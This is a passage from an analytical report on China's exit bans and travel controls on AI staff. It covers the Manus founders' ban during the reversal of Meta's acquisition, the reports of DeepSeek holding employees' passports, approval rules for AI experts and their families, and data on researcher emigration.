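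A Chinese engineer at a Chinese lab has no foreign government to ask for help, so the cases on the Alliance's list are a better guide than Mao's or O'Halloran's to what would happen to her. But most of those cases involve people the state regards as opponents, and officials may be more flexible with someone they want to stay on good terms with.

The cases on the list give little reason to expect a legal challenge to succeed. Lin Qilei, a lawyer stopped at Beijing's airport in 2015, asked for an administrative review and then sued. Both failed, and his passport has since expired. Liu Sixin, another lawyer, asked the Beijing police through contacts when his ban would end, and heard that it renewed automatically. The police told Zhang Yi, a sales distributor, that his ban would end in February 2023. When he applied for a passport that month, they refused on the spot and told him that he was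 under a long-term ban and shouldn't come back. All three knew more about the system than an engineer is likely to know, or had at least tried harder to find out.

Some people escape. Wroldsen mentions foreigners who left China on a jet ski, in a tanker and in the boot of a car. The activist Xiang Li left illegally in 2017 after two years under a ban and later received asylum in the United States. Lu Siwei, a lawyer, reached Laos in July 2023, but police there arrested him and sent him back. In April 2025 a court sentenced him to 11 months in prison for crossing the border illegally. A well-paid AI researcher with a family in Hangzhou would need a strong desire to leave to take that risk.

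An exit ban takes almost no money or effort from the authorities. They don't have to hold the person in custody, bring charges or prove a case, and the person can keep working. A ban is therefore an easy first step for officials who are unsure what to do about someone, and they have little reason to decide quickly whether to lift it.

### How foreign firms reacted

Wells Fargo suspended all travel to China after the authorities stopped Mao from leaving, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Halts China Travel After Banker's Exit Blocked* (2025). The bank could do this fairly easily because its Beijing and Shanghai branches had only about 63 employees. A manufacturer with factories in China would find it much harder.

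Lester Ross, a lawyer who heads the China policy committee of the American Chamber of Commerce, told Reuters in 2023 that more companies were asking how to prepare for exit bans. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China said that the bans "send a very mixed signal" while the government was trying to attract investment. Jörg Wuttke, then its president, was mainly worried about vague wording in the revised espionage law and asked whether companies could still do due diligence.

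Survey evidence is thin. Carr and Wroldsen asked on LinkedIn whether foreigners with business ties to China would travel there once Covid restrictions ended. Of the 20 people who answered publicly, 55% said definitely or probably. Of another 34 who answered privately, only 38% did. One explained that they feared the consequences of answering openly, whichever answer they gave. In a similar poll of 121 people by the magazine ChinaFile in June 2021, 45% expected to go and 40% did not. None of these polls used a proper sample, and people may have had other reasons to stay away, including quarantine. Still, the gap between the public and private answers suggests that people who worry about China's reaction publicly understate how worried they are.

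The Foreign Ministry's standard reply is that China handles entry and exit according to law. When its spokesman explained Mao's ban, he called it an individual case and said China still welcomed business travellers. Reporters also asked that day about a US Commerce Department employee who could not leave China, reportedly because he had not disclosed his government job on a visa application. The spokesman said he had "no details to share" and repeated that China follows the law.

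The reply that exit bans are imposed "according to law" is probably true in most business cases, as Carr and Wroldsen's findings suggest. It isn't very reassuring, though, because the law is so broad. A company deciding whether to send someone to Shanghai still can't tell from it how likely a ban is or how to avoid one.

When a ban leads a bank to cancel its trips or an investor to go elsewhere, the harm falls on local governments and the Ministry of Commerce, not on the officials who imposed the ban. With AI staff, the equivalent loss would be of Chinese researchers abroad. A few well-publicised bans could persuade some of them not to come home, even for a visit, because they can be stopped from leaving China only if they go there.

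### Keeping know-how in the country

In the cases above, the authorities wanted testimony or money from the bankers, consultants and leasing executive, and did not say they were keeping anyone for technical knowledge. None of the 63 entries on the Alliance's list gives expertise as a reason either, although many give no reason.

The closest precedent from before 2026 is the reported passport custody of some rare-earth specialists, which involved no exit ban.

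This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the counts was designed to find such people. Carr and Wroldsen looked for foreigners in business disputes and left out political and criminal cases. Reuters searched court records. The Alliance's contacts are mostly activists. A Chinese chip engineer whom a ministry stopped from leaving China in 2019 would have appeared in none of these counts, and would have had good reason to hide the ban to protect their job.

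Officials could also stop someone from leaving the country because of their know-how and record another reason. They could easily describe an AI founder as a witness, because a startup has many investors, suppliers and former partners, any of whom might be under investigation. If a ban began the week after a foreign company made the founder an offer, the timing would be suspicious, but outsiders could seldom prove anything from it.

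Still, China probably rarely used exit bans to retain engineers before 2026. If it had done so regularly, some of them would probably have talked about it after emigrating, as several activists did. Officials had no rule written for this purpose until Order No. 841, and for most of the period they may have seen little need for one. The first prominent case in AI, involving the two Manus co-founders, became public only in March 2026.

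## The Manus founders

In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive of the AI startup Manus, and Ji Yichao, its chief scientist, from Singapore to Beijing to answer questions about the company's sale to Meta. The two men then learned that they could not leave China. Within six months the sale had been reversed and they were running an independent company again. An unnamed source says the ban has since ended, though China has never publicly confirmed that it existed.

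### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. The Beijing company behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in April 2022, and a Singapore company of the same name was founded in about 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis of the case. Manus launched in March 2025 and grew quickly. That spring the US venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it.

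In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. According to press reports cited by Chambers, it took most of its China-based employees along. The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou adds in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that it cut its workforce in China, but he gives no number. By December, according to the company, it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

American policy may have prompted the move as much as Chinese policy did. Gordon (2026) points out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and that the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's investment. A Singaporean company could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls keep out of China.

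On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, and the usual figure of about $2 billion comes from the press. The acquisition closed that same month, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a client note from the law firm O'Melveny, though some later articles call it "proposed". By April, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and earlier investors such as the Chinese internet company Tencent had received their money, according to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites. Beijing therefore had to reverse a completed sale, which is much harder than blocking a pending one.

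### The review and the summons

The Ministry of Commerce took the first official step on 8 January 2026, when it announced that it would assess, with other departments, whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports, outbound investment, data transfers and acquisitions.

The exit ban is known only from unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported on 25 March that the NDRC had summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Three people told the newspaper about the meeting, where officials asked about possible breaches of foreign investment rules involving Manus's Chinese entities. Only two of the three described the ban, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta as founders barred*. Reuters, citing the same Financial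 Times report, said that both men could still travel within China and that Manus was looking for legal help.

A Wall Street Journal headline carried by The Wire China also reported that Manus's leaders could not leave, and that Beijing was weighing penalties for key figures. The Journal and the Financial Times may have spoken to the same people. The day after the Financial Times report, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

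On 27 April the NDRC announced that its office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, is one sentence long and gives no reasons. The decision was the first publicly confirmed use of the security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026).

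### Whether the sale was lawful

Meta told Reuters in March that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", and used the same words after the April order. On its face, a US company had bought a Singaporean one. Singapore's government said in July that the affair had broken no local law and that Singapore respected other countries' security concerns, according to a headline in the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

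China treats the deal as foreign investment because its law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly", and Manus's early research, founders and core team all came from China. A buyer who gains control of a Chinese business in key technologies or important internet services must file for review beforehand. Meta and Beijing presumably disagree about whether Meta had to file. The April notice did not settle this, since it cited no violation and the review office can prohibit a deal on security grounds even if no one has broken a rule.

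Officials have not published their security argument in detail, but Kenneth Zhou reconstructs it. Manus's engineers developed its technology largely in China, its systems reportedly depended on data connected to China, and the sale would have given both to a US rival, along with a skilled team. The move to Singapore looked like an attempt to escape Chinese regulation. In NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), the Singapore-based political scientist Dylan Loh listed talent first among the things Beijing wants to keep from leaking.

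The argument seems stronger as a warning to other companies than as an account of how much Manus mattered to China. Gordon thinks Manus may not have been particularly strategic and that Beijing acted because the "Singapore-washing" was so obvious. If a well-known startup could develop its product in Beijing, move its staff and sell itself to Meta within a year, others would probably have tried the same.

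### How the sale came undone

Meta started to separate itself from Manus about a month after the order. From the start of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees to stop using Manus for new work, according to a memo seen by Bloomberg and described in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. By 19 June, the early investors were planning to buy it for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026), which cites The Information.

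On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day it announced its sale to Meta (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). On 1 September, it announced that the separation was complete and that Xiao, Ji and a third co-founder, Zhang Tao, were back in charge. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia China, had paid Meta $2 billion for the shares, according to market sources cited in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

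### When the ban ended

No official notice or press report gives the date on which the ban ended, but the reports narrow it down to a few weeks.

In mid-August the Financial Times, again citing unnamed people, reported that China planned to lift the ban. Xiao had told employees that he would soon return to Singapore, but regulators led by the NDRC still had to give final approval to the plan to undo the sale, according to RTP's Portuguese summary, *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). On 8 October, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, citing an unnamed source, reported in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) that the restrictions on both men had been lifted. It added that Xiao had been travelling between China and Singapore and was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus released a new version of its agent.

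The ban on Xiao therefore probably ended between mid-August and 28 September, and the ban on Ji by 8 October. Each lasted roughly five to seven months. Xiao's presence in Singapore is the best evidence, because many people there could have seen him, whereas only officials can check the border database.

The number of people affected is less certain. The March reports name two, but RTP refers to Xiao and "other" members of management, including Ji.

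### The legal basis for the ban

No authority has published the legal basis. It can't have been Order No. 841, which the State Council published four months after the summons.

The national security provision, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, fits best because it requires no violation and the NDRC's office was already handling the deal's national security review. Living in Singapore would not exempt Xiao and Ji as long as they were Chinese citizens.

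The other items fit poorly. Nobody reported a criminal case, a civil suit or an unpaid tax bill. According to Kenneth Zhou's summary, the rules on security reviews let the authorities make the parties sell shares or restore the earlier situation, and impose credit-related sanctions on those who disobey. He mentions no power to stop anyone from travelling, and the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce could not have added one in their own rules.

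The technology clause of Order No. 841 might not have covered Xiao and Ji even if it had been in force, since the Ministry of Commerce never announced a violation. Chambers also notes that the catalogue's controls on speech and interactive AI apply only to technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Nothing public shows that Manus's technology fell under those controls.

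There may also have been no formal decision at first. An official may have told the two men to stay, and they may have thought it unwise to try to leave. No report describes a border officer turning either of them back. Lianhe Zaobao's headline uses 边控, the usual Chinese term for a block at the border, which suggests a formal ban, but journalists may use the word loosely.

### What the ban could reach

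The ban worked only because Xiao and Ji came to Beijing, since Chinese border officers could not have stopped them in Singapore. They had good reason to come while the review was still open. Chambers explains that the parties can change or withdraw a deal during a review, and that they have to persuade the regulators before the decision because nobody can appeal it afterwards. Staying away would also have looked like an admission that the move to Singapore was meant to escape Chinese control.

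The next founder invited this way will know what happened to these two, and may well send a lawyer or offer a video call instead. The tactic should therefore work less well each time, except against people with parents, property or another company in China.

Even with both men in China, nearly everything else Meta had bought was out of Beijing's reach. About a hundred other employees worked abroad, and Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations. Any code and data it had taken over would have stayed where they were. Xiao was evidently still in touch with employees in August, so the ban did not cut the founders off from their staff. If Beijing's main worry was that Meta would learn how Manus's agent worked, confining two people in March, three months after the sale closed, did very little to prevent that.

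The ban was more useful as leverage. Meta had paid for a team that these two men led, and it could not bring them to Singapore or California while the ban lasted. The ban also gave the founders a strong personal reason to find buyers quickly.

### The ban and the order compared

The order to undo the sale was probably the main reason Meta and Manus began to unwind it. In the weeks between the summons and the order, neither company made any reported concession, and Meta publicly defended the deal. The data barrier, the search for money and the buyback all came after 27 April.

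The order also had a much wider reach, applying to every party to the deal, including investors such as Tencent, whose main business is in China and who could hardly ignore a final decision from the NDRC. These investors supplied the money that let Meta leave without a large loss. They would probably have done so even if Xiao and Ji had been free to travel.

But an order like this can return shares more easily than people. If the founders had been living in California, Meta could have given back the company and kept them as employees, and the investors would have paid $2 billion for a product without the people who knew best how to improve it. There is no report that anyone considered this, but the ban ruled it out for the two people who mattered most and gave them a strong reason to rebuild Manus. The company had a hundred-odd staff in Singapore in early December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's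 *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). It isn't clear how many of them had worked for Manus before the sale.

The timing suggests that the ban also served to ensure that the founders complied. The plan to lift it became public in the same week that Manus announced its separation, and regulators had told the company that its operations would be unaffected once it had left Meta, according to 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. A more innocent explanation is that Beijing routinely keeps people in the country during an investigation, as Gordon notes, and this one was ending. The dates fit both explanations, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

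Beijing's aims are clearer from the outcome it accepted. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that regulators had stopped the sale and that the company now had mainly Chinese owners. Manus raised more than $500 million in October at a valuation of $4 billion, and the 17 jobs it advertised that day were all in Beijing. But its overseas headquarters stayed in Singapore, and Xiao could go back there. The authorities had kept the founders in China while the company's ownership was in dispute, but did not insist that they stay once Meta was out.

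## Press reports on DeepSeek, Alibaba and other AI staff

Almost everything outsiders know about travel restrictions on staff at Chinese AI labs comes from four reports, one by The Wall Street Journal, one by the US technology news site The Information and two by Bloomberg. All four rely on unnamed sources. Many other articles retell them, and some change the facts, especially about who took DeepSeek engineers' passports.

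| Outlet and date | Unnamed sources | Restriction | Who imposed it | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, 28 February 2025 | People familiar with the matter | Advice to avoid the United States | Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang | Leading AI founders and researchers |
| The Information, March 2025 | Three people on travel, two others on investors | No free travel abroad | DeepSeek's executives | Some staff who develop models |
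| Bloomberg, 26 May 2026 | People familiar with the matter | Prior approval for trips abroad | Government agencies | People in advanced AI work at private firms whom the agencies consider strategically important |
| Bloomberg, 28 September 2026 | Several people, two of whom knew of notices already given | Prior approval for relatives' trips | Government agencies | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives |

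### Advice to avoid the United States

Officials gave the advice mainly because they thought AI experts might reveal confidential information abroad and feared that the United States might use a detained executive as a bargaining chip, according to Timsina's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025), a Reuters summary of the Journal's report. In 2018, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the United States' request.

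Fear of detention and fear of leaks would justify rather different restrictions. Detention is mainly a risk for well-known founders, and only in the United States or a country that might hand them over. A little-known engineer has little reason to fear arrest, but could give away a training method as easily in Singapore as in California.

The advice seems to have covered more than the United States. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that it applied to Western countries generally and that travellers had to give a detailed account of their contacts after returning. That requirement suggests officials expected some people to go anyway.

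The warnings came from officials in the technology hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. A few weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had met leading AI figures and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty", so founders who heard him would probably have taken the officials' advice seriously.

The White House and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Standard's copy of the same article. Less than three weeks after the Journal's report, Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) described the advice as a government order "prohibiting" visits to the United States, then went back to calling it advice further down.

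### The report on DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a small AI lab in Hangzhou, Zhejiang, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. In March, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information cited three people familiar with the company in reporting that its executives had in recent weeks forbidden some of the employees who develop its models from travelling abroad "freely".

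The word "freely" leaves room for trips that the company approves. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*, an Indian retelling, reports that High-Flyer held the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave without approval. On this account, an employer ran both the passport custody and the travel approvals.

Other outlets credit The Information with the passport detail. Kylie Robison of The Verge wrote in a short note that DeepSeek had taken the passports of "some key employees". The stated purpose was to protect confidential information that could amount to trade secrets "or even state secrets". The note is copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev under the title *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*. As with other private companies, it is doubtful that DeepSeek could legally keep employees' passports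 against their will.

DeepSeek had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, so "some" of DeepSeek's model developers might mean a few dozen people. Nobody has published an exact figure, and neither NDTV nor Firstpost quotes a reply from DeepSeek or High-Flyer.

#### Screening investors

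Two other people told Osawa and Liu that Zhejiang's provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Investors often ask detailed technical questions before they commit money, so the screening could help prevent leaks of know-how. It may also have suited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Firstpost mentions reports that he was reluctant to take on new owners who might influence how he ran the company.

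DeepSeek later raised money despite the screening. In April 2026, according to The Information's *Deepseek* page, the company had recently begun its first fundraising, and Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation above $20 billion. The Information's Jing Yang later reported that DeepSeek had closed a round of more than $7 billion, with a five-year lockup on investors' shares.

By then, Beijing was also controlling investment in other labs. The Next Web reports that in late April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. It isn't publicly known whether Zhejiang turned any investor away from DeepSeek.

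Noqta (2026), a technology site, adds that Zhejiang officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, but it gives no source. Such an instruction could do more to keep the team together than holding passports, because an engineer doesn't need a passport to join a rival in Beijing.

### How the DeepSeek story changed

The Information attributed the travel restriction to company executives. Within days, other outlets were attributing it to the Chinese government.

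NDTV's article shows how easily this could happen. It opens by reporting that the passports of multiple employees "have been confiscated", without saying who took them. The next sentence is about the government tightening rules on DeepSeek to prevent leaks and stop key employees from leaving. High-Flyer appears only after that, so a reader who stopped early would probably blame the government. NDTV also describes Robison as citing three unnamed sources. She was relaying The Information's sources, but a reader could easily think they were The Verge's.

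On 17 March, Firstpost made the government's role more explicit, describing DeepSeek as working under "stricter government-influenced regulations". It correctly reported that High-Flyer held the passports, but later wrote that China was defending its AI technology "by seizing passports". Novyny.LIVE's *DeepSeek developers now under travel restrictions from China* cites Firstpost and opens with this later claim, saying that China itself bans developers from travelling and takes their passports, although the text below still says High-Flyer takes them.

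ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* reconciles the two versions by adding the claim that High-Flyer "has been compelled" to store the documents. The opening paragraphs of The Information's report, which describe the travel restriction, don't mention that High-Flyer was compelled to do this.

On 22 March, The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* repeated the story from TechCrunch and other outlets, which got it from The Information. The article attributes the confiscation to the Chinese government in its first sentence and to High-Flyer in its third.

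Other details of the story changed in the same direction:

- Osawa and Liu compared DeepSeek's new status to that of a national treasure. NDTV and Firstpost wrote that Xi's administration had given it that label, and Jain's *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers* turned the comparison into an official declaration.
- Zhejiang's screening of investors before meetings became, in NDTV and Firstpost, a direct say for the Chinese government in who could invest.

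The Decoder was more careful. It wrote that nobody had confirmed whether the restrictions came from DeepSeek's management or from the authorities.

Accounts of the DeepSeek case changed again in 2026, when journalists used it as background to Bloomberg's May report. The Next Web dated the case to "earlier this year", a year too late. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026) dated it to December 2025, credited the report to Bloomberg and described the people affected as executives. King of Computer Media's *China Expands AI Talent Exit Controls* (2026) states in a headline that executives at both Alibaba and DeepSeek were reportedly asked to surrender their passports.

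The claim about passports at other companies appears to come from this confusion. The Next Web attributes it to Bloomberg, but the syndicated text of Bloomberg's May article describes approval and reporting of trips, not employers collecting passports. Until another newsroom independently reports such a case, DeepSeek is the only private AI lab with a reasonably well-sourced report of holding employees' passports.

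#### Whether officials were behind it

Officials may still have asked DeepSeek to restrict its staff. Zhejiang's provincial government was screening the company's investors, and provincial officials were among those warning AI leaders about travel to the United States. The reported concern about state secrets also sounds more like a government's reason than a hedge fund's. If a provincial official had told Liang to keep his best engineers in the country, Liang might have presented the rule as the company's own.

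The wording of the original report suggests that the travel restriction came from DeepSeek itself. In two consecutive sentences, Osawa and Liu attributed the restriction to company executives and the investor screening to the provincial government, so they were willing to name the government when their sources did. DeepSeek also had good commercial reasons to protect what its engineers knew. It gives away its finished models, so much of its advantage lies in knowing how to make the next one.

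DeepSeek's management probably imposed the rule, though officials may have encouraged it. Whether the company or the state is responsible could matter a lot to an engineer, because a company has no right to keep the passport of someone who resigns, while an agency that wants to keep that person in China can impose an exit ban.

### Prior approval at private firms

Bloomberg's report of 26 May 2026 is the first of the four to describe a government requirement rather than advice. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), agencies had begun requiring people involved in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important to get approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. Bloomberg's sources did not name the authorities or the people affected.

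Nusca points out that the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private firms were new. Officials also chose people in an unusual way. Rules for public employees usually go by rank or post, so most people can work out whether they are covered. Under the arrangement Bloomberg described, a 26-year-old who had solved a hard training problem might need approval even if the vice-president in charge of her department did not, and she might not find out until an official called.

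Choosing people this way makes sense if the aim is to protect tacit knowledge, because a lab's organisation chart doesn't reliably show who knows how to rescue a failing training run. But officials would need someone inside the lab to tell them who has this knowledge. The companies have probably helped choose the names, much as rare-earth companies reportedly had to supply lists of experts, though Bloomberg did not report any such lists for AI.

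Some secondhand reports described the requirement much more broadly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* applies it to "people working in AI at private firms", which would cover a huge number of ordinary programmers. The Next Web describes a scenario in which the controls grow from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers, but gives no source for the figure. It reasonably argues that the controls would become harder to enforce as the number grew.

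AI Tool Briefing summarized the new rule as "No clearance, no boarding pass", but Bloomberg did not report anything that definite about what happens at the airport.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not comment when Bloomberg asked, but their silence is weak evidence of whether the report was true. If it was true, a denial would have contradicted their own staff. Even if it was false, a denial would have meant speaking publicly about a national security matter.

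### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that officials also required travel approval for the spouses and children of certain AI and chipmaking executives whose work they considered critical to national security. According to 黃, agencies planned to add more people over time. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists to clear their families' trips.

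The officials apparently spoke to the specialists, not to their spouses. This suggests that the rule could be enforced through the specialists' jobs, without entering relatives' names in any border database. For example, an executive who is told that her husband's trip needs approval can expect trouble at work if he goes without it.

According to SecurityLab's Russian-language article *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had not commented publicly, and officials had published no list of the posts, companies or criteria involved.

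Controls on key university researchers, nuclear scientists and heads of state companies already sometimes covered their relatives, according to 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. 吳 also relays speculation that the real purpose of restricting relatives is to stop whole families from fleeing. This is plausible, but it comes from outside observers, not from Bloomberg's sources.

Other outlets also changed Bloomberg's report in retelling it. The headline of Monitor's Slovenian article *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) says that top AI experts may not travel abroad, but the text describes an approval requirement. The headline of 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) describes the people affected as families of secret-bearing staff. The difference matters legally because Bloomberg described founders and executives whom officials considered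 important, most of whom probably have no formal secrecy designation.

#### No obvious legal basis

Bloomberg published the report 13 days after Order No. 841 took effect. 吳 connects the two, writing that the order gave officials a legal basis for tightening the controls. He describes the order as allowing restrictions on people who may endanger industrial or technological security, but omits the condition that they must have broken a rule.

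Lawyers such as Zhou read the order as applying only when someone has committed a violation. Song and Guan also write that it does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives who apply for foreign residence or nationality. They are discussing emigration, but the technology clause can't easily cover a holiday either, because it applies to citizens who have broken a rule, and a teacher married to an AI executive has not broken one.

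If officials are using any formal power over relatives, it is most likely Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which applies to citizens who may endanger national security or interests. Police have already cited national security to stop Li Wenzu, the wife of a human rights lawyer, from leaving. Applying the provision to an AI executive's child would require a strained argument, because the danger must come from the person being stopped. A ministry would have to argue that letting the child leave is dangerous because the parent might follow.

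A child with only a foreign nationality would be even harder to stop from leaving, because the equivalent list for foreigners does not include national security.

### Escalation, or better reporting

The sequence of reports suggests that controls tightened steadily, from advice in early 2025 to prior approval in May 2026 and restrictions on families in September 2026. Most retellings describe this trend, and it is probably broadly right. Bloomberg's sources described the family requirement as a recent extension, so at least that step appears to be a new restriction rather than an older one reported late.

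DeepSeek's reported passport custody in March 2025 was stricter than the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported 14 months later, and it came from an employer rather than the state. A few labs may have had strict internal rules before any agency acted, and the agencies may then have taken over and extended the practice. Alternatively, the agencies may have been involved from the beginning, and reporters learned of it only in 2026.

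It is also unclear what caused the tightening. Many articles mention the controls together with Meta's purchase of Manus, but according to 黃, there is no evidence that the Manus case directly caused the restrictions on technology staff and their families. InternetUA's summary, however, mentions that the sale had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent.

The four reports omit the most important fact, which is how often officials refuse permission to travel, and none of them describes a refused trip. If the agencies approve 95 out of 100 requests within a few days, the requirement is an irritating form of reporting. If they approve holidays in Thailand but refuse most trips to the United States, it works as an exit ban for the destinations that matter. Bloomberg's statement that the measures are not a total ban is compatible with both possibilities.

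### Looking for outside evidence

AI researchers often present their work at international conferences, so their attendance could provide a check on the press reports, but conference programmes don't show who attended. They list a paper's authors, and usually only one or two of them, often the most junior, present it. If a student presents a paper co-written by a famous DeepSeek engineer, the reason could be a travel restriction, a refused American visa or a work deadline.

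A person seen abroad was not under an exit ban when they made the trip, but they may have needed an agency's approval to travel and received it.

A better test would follow a fixed group of senior authors at Alibaba, DeepSeek and similar firms, and count their trips abroad before and after early 2026. Researchers at Chinese universities would be a useful comparison because they face the same visa problems, though an imperfect one because many have long needed approval to travel. If trips fell sharply among company staff but not among university researchers, that would be fairly good evidence of the controls. Nobody appears to have published such a count by December 2026.

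The best-known absence, Liang's from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, is weak evidence of travel restrictions. He was invited but declined, according to The Asia Business Daily. The summit took place before both the Journal's report and the reported restrictions at DeepSeek, and Liang, who had become world-famous a few weeks earlier, might have had many other reasons to stay at home.

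Some evidence suggests that there is no complete ban on travel by AI executives. Xiao Hong of Manus was in Singapore on 28 September 2026, the day Bloomberg published the report about families. But the authorities had only just lifted his exit ban, so his case is weak evidence about engineers at Alibaba.

Contact with foreigners inside China has also become harder. In July 2026 a US congressional commission on relations with China visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, its first such visit in seven years. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that the commission could not get many of the meetings it wanted, including with some of China's leading technology companies. Its vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called that "itself a data point".

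The companies' refusal suggests caution, but it isn't direct evidence of travel restrictions. Officials may have told them to refuse, or they may have seen no benefit in talking to a body that advises Congress on the threat from China. The visit also came as the US government was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using models made by the American lab Anthropic. Still, a company that won't let its staff meet Americans in Hangzhou is probably reluctant to send them to California.

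### How far the reports can be trusted

There is good support for the general claim that Chinese officials and at least one company have discouraged or restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff. Three newsrooms reported it over 19 months, each relying on its own unnamed sources. The claim is also consistent with officials' public actions, including ordering Meta and Manus to undo their deal and adding a technology clause to the exit rules. Neither the companies nor the authorities are known to have denied any of the four reports.

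The specific claims are less well supported because each comes from one newsroom. Only The Information had sources for the claim about passports at DeepSeek, and only Bloomberg had sources for prior approval and the restrictions on relatives. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's May report when The Standard carried its summary. Bloomberg's September report does not independently confirm the May report, since the two may share sources. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) relies on Bloomberg and adds no source of its own, as do the other foreign-language accounts of the September report.

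The reports do not establish how many people need approval, which agency decides, what law it relies on, or whether border officers have the names. One written notice to an engineer could answer most of these questions, but officials may have avoided putting anything in writing.

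## Workforce data on whether AI researchers leave China

Researchers who leave a leading Chinese AI lab mostly seem to join another Chinese company or start one. Few of those whose departures have become public since 2025 went abroad. Exit controls therefore seem to address a small part of a lab's staff losses, although nobody publishes a count of the AI researchers who emigrate from China each year.

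A Chinese lab can lose a researcher who moves abroad, joins or founds a Chinese rival, stops working, or stays in the job but does very little. An exit ban prevents only the move abroad. It may increase the other losses, because a researcher in Hangzhou who can't take a job in California can still take one at another lab in the city.

When a researcher moves to a Chinese rival, her lab loses as much as if she had moved abroad, but the state loses much less, because she and her skills are still in the country. The move would matter to the state if it took over one lab and wanted the team that had built the lab's models, because it would then have to bring in some of those people from competitors.

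### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of 223 authors, 201 had usable records, and 111 of those (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, most for a single year. By 2025, only 15 of the 49 were still at an American institution.

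The two researchers inferred where people had lived using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that records the institution printed beside each author's name. If a person's papers, sorted by date, list Peking University, then Stanford, then DeepSeek, a script records a move from China to the United States and back.

This method misses anything that doesn't appear on a paper. Someone who took a master's degree in London without publishing looks as if they never left China, and so does someone who interned at Google for a summer. A move shows up only when the researcher next publishes a paper, and never if the new employer doesn't let its staff publish.

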